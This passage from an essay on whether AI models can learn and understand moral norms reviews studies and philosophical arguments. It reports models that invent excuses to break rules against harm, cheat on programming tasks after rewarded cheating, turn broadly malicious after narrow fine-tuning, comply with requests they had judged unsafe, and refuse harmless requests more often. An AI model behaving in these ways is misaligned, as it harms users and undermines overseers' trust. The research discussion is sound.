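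The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of training. The models that had learned the rules reached 60% by then and roughly matched the original model after 120 steps. Learning the rules delayed the change but did not prevent it. The delay did not depend on the rule against harm, since a model that had learned only the other rules showed about the same delay.

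The models retained the rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they generated reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary mathematics problem. Knowing a rule and its purpose can help a learner find the right exceptions, but it also helps a learner with an incentive to break the rule find an excuse. Reminding the models of their rules did not restore their refusals.

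In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the models learned to cheat there too. But on written tasks that did not involve programming, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. So some of what they had learned earlier survived in situations the bad rewards did not cover.

Khursheed and colleagues also compared three versions of the rules. One gave no reasons, another said only that the model had to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from a value. The models misbehaved at similar rates and made similar excuses with all three versions. By contrast, Li and colleagues had found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

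In the third version, the model was to avoid harm out of loyalty to America, because the country's lead in AI depends on the world's trust in American AI. That reason has little to do with why harming people is wrong, so the result is good evidence that not every reason protects a rule, but weaker evidence about moral reasons. The result also comes from a single model, trained on the rules once for each version.

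### Lessons that spread too far or not far enough

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can affect its behavior far beyond them. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts how they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

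Most of the effect disappeared when the examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the apparent purpose must have made the difference. Writing insecure code for a student who has asked for it is helpful, but secretly putting it in someone's program is a betrayal. Askell and colleagues feared that narrow rules would have this kind of effect on a model, which helps explain why they give reasons.

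One explanation is that the model infers from the examples what sort of character would produce them, and takes on the traits of one of the many malicious characters in its pretraining data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this explanation. Blocking a pattern of activity that existed in the network before fine-tuning prevented the broad misbehaviour, and adding the same pattern to an unaltered model produced it.

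Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the fine-tuning can partly predict where it will appear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways.

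Training a model on good traits can also improve its other behaviour. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes an OpenAI study in which researchers devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests of other behaviour. It also refused harmless requests more often, 2.7% of the time instead of 1.5%.

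Developers would like to know beforehand what else a lesson will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Claude's constitution, trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on the others. Let a be the model's score for acting on some other value before the training, from 0 to 1, and a′ its score afterwards. The effect G is

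G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose a model scores 0.60 for honesty when honesty conflicts with other values. If training it on kindness raises this to 0.70, G is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25, so the training has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. If the score instead falls to 0.45, G is −0.15/0.60, or −0.25.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects. Predictions based on how similar two values' written descriptions were had a correlation of only 0.05 with the results. Comparing the models' internal activity when they acted on each value worked better, with a correlation of 0.45, though the most that any such comparison could achieve was about 0.89. A developer therefore cannot tell from the wording of a constitution how teaching one of its values will affect the rest. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to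 be warmer made them more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

The researchers also trained 64 models on six values each. Models whose six values had similar internal patterns kept to them better after the researchers inserted a contrary answer into the conversation. This gives some support for teaching a coherent character rather than a collection of unrelated rules.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people and computer systems. Poor generalisation is compatible with the results of *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues had shown seven months earlier that some training data generalise much better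 than others. Even the best data may leave many situations uncovered.

### How many stories it took

Anthropic's most efficient dataset contained 3 million tokens of advice, about as much text as 25 novels. If each conversation was around 1,500 tokens long, the dataset held about 2,000 conversations, close to the number of times a year that a mother might correct a small child for harming others. The set of 12,000 stories was larger, and a parent who read one aloud every night would need almost 33 years to finish it. The rate of blackmail was still falling when the constitution documents reached 350 million tokens.

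Researchers chose these amounts to get good results, not to find the smallest amount that would work. Gradient descent can also be fairly quick when a model has already learned the alternatives and only has to favour one. Baines and colleagues needed only 164 examples to switch a model from following its charter to choosing the cheapest crew. But that is still far more than one example, and every model in these experiments had already been pretrained.

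The content of the training examples mattered at least as much as their number. With about the same amount of text, examples that also discussed the ethics worked far better than examples of good conduct alone. The same algorithm therefore does much better on morals when its data include some of what parents and teachers add when they tell a child that something is right or wrong. However, none of these experiments produced a lasting change in a model's conduct by training it on a single story.

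## Following a norm and understanding it

Some philosophers think that acquiring a moral norm in the full sense includes understanding why an act is wrong. For them, reliable conduct would not be enough, whether it came from training on reasons or from a single well-chosen sentence. They have mostly raised this objection against machines that learn from many examples, but it also applies to people who learn from one instruction.

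A case about jokes can test both kinds of learner. A boy imitates Leo's stammer in front of the class. The teacher tells Nina, who laughed, that the joke was cruel, but doesn't explain why. A developer trains a network on 1,000 jokes that people have rated "cruel" or "fine". The test for both Nina and the network is a new kind of joke. Ruth sings badly without realising it, and her classmates present her with a made-up prize for the best voice in the school. The joke contains only praise, and Ruth is the only person who doesn't get it.

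### Right by luck

Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a system that learns morals only from what people say can be right only by luck. If bullies had rated the 1,000 jokes, the same training would have produced a network that approved of imitating Leo. Delphi's critics made a related complaint about relying on majority opinion.

Conventions do not raise this problem. The belief that people should wear suits to meetings can rest only on what other people do and expect, so a learner has no deeper standard to meet by luck. Olson holds that a moral belief counts as knowledge only if the learner can justify it from a basic principle, such as the principle against harming others. Olson therefore proposes a test in which reversed verdicts should change a system's views on conventions but not its moral views. Olson and Forbus later ran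 this kind of test with their "Inverted World".

Olson argues that a developer can't ensure a system passes the test by choosing good data before release, because later data could override the earlier lessons. It is easy to expose a machine to millions of bad examples, while exposing a person to that many would take years or even lifetimes. Experiments by Khursheed and colleagues support this worry, since models that had learned rules against harm gave harmful answers once further training rewarded such answers.

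Olson proposes building in moral principles, but a machine with built-in principles also depends on luck, since its programmers have to choose good ones. Olson takes this objection seriously and does not claim to have answered it. People depend on luck too, because nobody chooses their parents. If having moral norms required that one's teachers not be a matter of luck, nobody would have any. The argument is more convincing as a warning about what happens after training. A learner that gives up its view of cruelty as soon as enough people contradict it has a poor grasp of cruelty, even if its first teachers were good.

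### When norms conflict

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, objects to the usual way of fine-tuning language models, in which people compare several responses to the same prompt and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Millière argues that this gives a model separate tendencies to be helpful, honest and harmless, but no way to settle conflicts between them. If a pupil asks for a speech to go with Ruth's prize, being helpful conflicts with being kind. A model with only these tendencies might write the speech or refuse, depending on how the pupil words the request.

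People can often resolve such conflicts by deliberating. In an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, someone can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. Preventing the accident matters more, though the promise still counts. Millière thinks that genuine deliberation requires a machine to notice such a conflict even in an unfamiliar situation, judge how much each norm matters there, weigh the norms against each other, and act on the result. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, often failed to act on the result. It sometimes labelled a request unsafe in its reasoning, then complied anyway. Okamoto and colleagues later found a similar failure in models that bought toner from uncertified suppliers.

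People also give in to pressure, including from con artists. Millière replies that people resist much better when they have time to think, and that powerful machines should be more resistant than people. His reply is a good reason to want better training, but not an objection to gradient descent. Millière sees promise in an OpenAI method that uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make models reason about written safety policies before they answer, although it had not solved the problem. The gains that Kutasov and colleagues got from training on ethical reasoning also suggest that training models to reason about norms is promising.

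Groff and Symons go further in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*. They follow Aristotle in distinguishing good habits from practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation. They grant for the sake of argument that a machine could acquire the good habits of a "nice teenager", but deny that it could become wise. One of their examples is a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day and then gets a chance to see his favourite band in another town. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, whereas some adults would forgive him for going. Groff and Symons argue that machine learning can rank such different values only arbitrarily. Developers could add training examples that show which value comes first in which situation, but those examples would themselves need a ranking.

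A wise adult also had to learn which values matter most in which situations, so the regress seems to be a problem for people too. Groff and Symons can answer that human wisdom is a power that no rule or regularity describes. But they make this part of the definition of wisdom, so nothing a machine did could count against their conclusion. They also accept that Kantians and utilitarians need not share their view.

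However, part of their claim is testable. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of wrongs that violated different values, such as loyalty and fairness, and asked which was worse. If a model judges disloyalty worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than disobedience, it should also judge disloyalty worse than disobedience. Otherwise its choices do not fit any ranking. Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking, but only 8 did so with a probability of at least 90% for every choice. Reversing the order of the two wrongs in each pair changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons.

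A wise person might rank loyalty and fairness differently in different situations, but not because of which one a questioner mentioned first. So the models lacked something Groff and Symons consider essential. But Wasson and colleagues made the models answer without reasoning first, and the order of the options can sway people too. GPT-5.2 also did much better than the other models, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking, which would be surprising if machine learning systems could not rank values at all.

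### Noticing what matters

A person has to notice that a joke might hurt somebody before they can weigh its kindness against its humour. Graff (2024) calls this skill moral sensitivity, the ability to recognise which features of a situation matter morally, and how, without relying on a complete set of rules. The philosophers Graff draws on compare it to perception. In their view, a good friend sees that Ruth is about to be humiliated much as she would recognise Ruth's face. If they are right, learning morals is partly learning to perceive, which is supposedly the kind of task gradient descent suits.

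Graff nevertheless doubts that neural networks can acquire this skill reliably. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that any finite set of examples can be continued in endlessly many ways. People mostly continue them in the same way because they share a "form of life", which includes their bodies, feelings and upbringing. Graff imagines a care robot that seems to learn to stop a patient from eating gluten. It might instead have learned to object to anything that looks like bread, and nobody would notice until shops began to sell gluten-free bread.

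The teacher can correct Nina by asking in a serious voice how she would feel in Leo's place, and Nina's face and answer help the teacher tell whether she has understood. Graff thinks that when a network trained on labels makes a mistake, the developer can only give it more labels. Graff accepts that such a network might do the right thing often enough, but argues that we would have little reason to trust it in new situations. Machines that follow fixed rules might still be suitable for narrow, impersonal decisions, such as which patients to treat first after a disaster.

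This argument applies better to a network like the care robot's than to a language model. A teacher can ask a language model to imagine being Ruth, and it can answer in detail. Its answer is weaker evidence than Nina's, because the model does not share her body or childhood and may only have learned how people answer such questions. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, also finds that existing systems lack moral sensitivity, but does not see as strong a barrier to their acquiring it.

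### Knowing that an act is wrong without knowing why

Moral testimony is being told that an act is right or wrong. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argued that such testimony can give us moral knowledge but does not usually give us moral understanding. If her teacher is reliable, Nina now knows that the joke about Leo was cruel. But understanding is more like knowing how to ride a bicycle, which people learn by practice.

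Hills (2013) restates the criteria in *Moral Testimony*. To understand why an act is wrong, a person must correctly judge that it is wrong and what makes it wrong, and must have six abilities. Suppose the joke was cruel because it made people laugh at Leo for something he cannot help.

| Ability | What Nina could do if she understood |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See the point when the teacher explains what the joke did to Leo |
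| Explain it in her own words | Tell her brother why he should not imitate Leo |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Hear only what a joke did to Leo and conclude that it was cruel |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Hear that the prize makes a laughing stock of Ruth and conclude that it is cruel |
| Give the reason for the conclusion | Hear only that the joke about Leo was cruel and say why |
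| Give the reason for a similar conclusion | Hear only that the prize is cruel and say why |

Nina could even know the reason without understanding it. If the teacher had told her, she might repeat it correctly and still see nothing wrong with Ruth's prize. Hills discusses a similar example invented by the philosopher Karen Jones, in which a man named Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. When women explain why a subtle remark was sexist, he can follow their reasons, but he cannot recognise the next such remark by himself.

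Hills thinks understanding also affects the moral worth of an act. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

Other philosophers defend moral testimony. Sliwa (2012) argues that it does not differ from testimony about anything else, and gives other explanations for why relying on it can look odd. If someone has to ask whether killing innocent people is wrong, we worry about his ignorance, not about his asking. On a disputed question such as eating meat, it is hard to find a reliable person to ask. Julia Markovits compares moral advice to a doctor's. A patient who takes a medicine because the doctor recommended it has a good reason to take it, and Markovits thinks that acting on moral advice can have moral worth too.

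Hills agrees that children may rely on moral testimony and that Peter should believe the women, so the disagreement is mainly about what an ideal person would do. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa also rejects the list of abilities as too narrow and argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. On that view, Nina might understand cruelty without being able to explain it. But she would still need to recognise cruel jokes that nobody had told her about, and the teacher's sentence alone is not enough for that.

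Testimony can include reasons as well as verdicts. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can provide understanding when speaker and listener cooperate and the listener does not merely defer. In Olson's example, an adult wants a child to understand why she must not hit her brother with a bat. The adult should begin by reminding her that people matter, which she already accepts, rather than with the verdict. He should then point out that harming someone conflicts with this, and only then explain that a bat would harm her brother.

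### Two learners and two new jokes

The network in the example can do well on familiar jokes without understanding cruelty. Suppose 400 of its 1,000 jokes are cruel, and 380 of these mention somebody's body, speech or poverty. Only 30 of the 600 harmless jokes do. A network that calls a joke cruel whenever it mentions one of these subjects will be right about 380 cruel jokes and 570 harmless ones, an accuracy of 95%.

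It will still approve of Ruth's prize, which mentions only her talent. It will also make the opposite mistake, disapproving if Leo jokes about his own stammer at his birthday party and enjoys the laughter. The classifier that Fitzgerald tested with candy cigarettes failed in much the same way.

Nina has less to go on. The teacher's verdict fits a rule against imitating Leo, joking about how people speak, or laughing when the teacher is nearby. None of these rules covers Ruth's case. If Nina still sees that the prize is cruel, it is because she knew what it is like to be laughed at before the teacher spoke. A pretrained network might succeed for a similar reason, since novels contain plenty of false praise.

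Better teaching would help both learners. The developer could add 100 cruel jokes that consist of praise and 100 friendly ones about people's bodies or speech. The network's shortcut would then be right about only 950 of 1,200 jokes, or 79%, so gradient descent would favour a better rule if the network could represent one. The teacher could tell Nina that the joke made a laughing stock of Leo, which would rule out most of the mistaken rules at once, as long as she knows what a laughing stock is. The objections of Olson and Hills therefore apply mostly to teaching by verdicts alone, whether the learner receives one verdict or a thousand.

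### What would show understanding

One test is whether a learner's verdicts change when they should. Giving Ruth the prize is no longer cruel if she has planned the joke with her friends, but it is just as cruel if the prize is for dancing. If nobody has said whether Ruth knows about the joke, a learner that understands this should also ask. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises many tests of language models for using situations whose morally relevant features already stand out, and for not properly checking whether models notice missing information. Hills's six abilities leave a similar gap because each starts from an explanation, a reason or a verdict, whereas in the playground Nina has to notice for herself that the prize makes a laughing stock of Ruth.

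Explanations are weaker evidence, because a model can learn to produce good ones. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. All the models' explanations belonged mostly to the highest stages, but some models used them to justify choices typical of lower stages. More generally, a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, according to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026). *Position* (2026) reports that researchers who assess models' justifications do not usually test whether the reasoning supports the decision. They could test this by checking whether the reason a model gives for one verdict predicts its next few verdicts.

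Semler describes a man who decides not to tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. He does the right thing, but not for a moral reason, and we could find this out by watching what he does when no women are present. Semler thinks ChatGPT's reasons are all like this man's, because its training rewards responses that people rate highly. But adults also praise children for being kind, and some of those children come to care about kindness for its own sake. So we can't identify a motive just from how it was acquired. Semler accepts that children learn partly from praise and scolding, but adds that they later become able to reflect on moral principles. He doubts that this kind of training could give a model that ability.

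According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have also identified moral categories from a model's internal activity, although such representations can be brittle and biased. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. If suppressing the model's representation of Ruth's humiliation made it approve of the prize without changing its verdicts on harmless jokes, that would be better evidence that it does.

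### Whether children would pass

Nobody has given children this test, but earlier experiments suggest that many would pass only parts of it. When Rottman and colleagues taught seven-year-olds about aliens, the children accepted poor reasons as readily as good ones, and some younger children missed the point of the programme about the three-legged dog. But when Walker and Lombrozo asked children to explain a story, most could apply its moral.

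Many adults would fail too, since the ones Mikhail and colleagues questioned could not state the principles behind their own verdicts. If having a norm required all six of Hills's abilities, most people would lack many of the norms they live by. Hills treats understanding as an ideal and does not draw this conclusion. She thinks that some people who lack understanding should find somebody who can tell them what to do. It seems fairer to say that a child acquires a norm before she fully understands it, and to judge machines by the same standard.

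### Whether reliable judgement is enough

Functionalists define a mental capacity by what it enables its owner to do. On their view, a learner understands cruelty if it can reliably recognise new cases, explain why they are cruel, and change its verdicts when those reasons no longer apply. It does not matter whether the learner is a child or a network, or how it was taught. Hills's criteria fit this view well, since they are a list of abilities. Semler takes a functionalist approach and argues that moral agency does not require consciousness.

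Anyone who thinks understanding also requires a human form of life or Aristotelian wisdom needs to explain to the functionalist what difference it makes. If it helps a person recognise that Ruth's prize is cruel, researchers can test for that ability. If it never affects a verdict, reason or action, it is hard to see why acquiring a norm should require it. It might still matter for other questions, such as whether anyone can blame a machine for what it does.

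*Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues, more modestly, that developers do not need to establish that a system genuinely understands morality before they deploy it, and considers whether acceptable behaviour with intelligible reasons is enough in practice. That may be a sensible policy for some uses, but it does not address what understanding is.

It is less clear whether current models meet the functionalist standard. Semler concluded that language models only appear to have Hills's six abilities, especially those that involve new cases. But much of the evidence concerned general reasoning in models from 2023 and 2024, some of which could not multiply long numbers, so we can infer little from it about the models of late 2026.

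Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, give a more favourable assessment. Philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each of several hundred dilemmas should cover, and models scored poorly when other researchers marked their analyses against these lists. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write such lists themselves. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, whereas their ordinary analyses had scored 68% to 72%. In a larger comparison of 11 models, the philosophers missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of the philosophers'.

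These results are good evidence that models can identify what matters in a written dilemma, but a model that lists the right considerations may still write a poor analysis. A very small Llama model's lists covered 81% of the philosophers' points, while its ordinary analyses scored only 54%. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish listing considerations from organising them into a judgement, and the models that Wasson and colleagues tested were unstable when they had to choose between values.

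Graff's doubt about reliability also remains, because no finite set of tests can rule out a strange mistake in the next case. The same is true of people, but when Nina recognises that Ruth's prize is cruel, her teacher can reasonably assume that Nina will judge many other jokes as the teacher would, because the two of them have so much else in common. A developer has less reason to assume this about a network and would need to test it on many more kinds of joke before trusting it as much.
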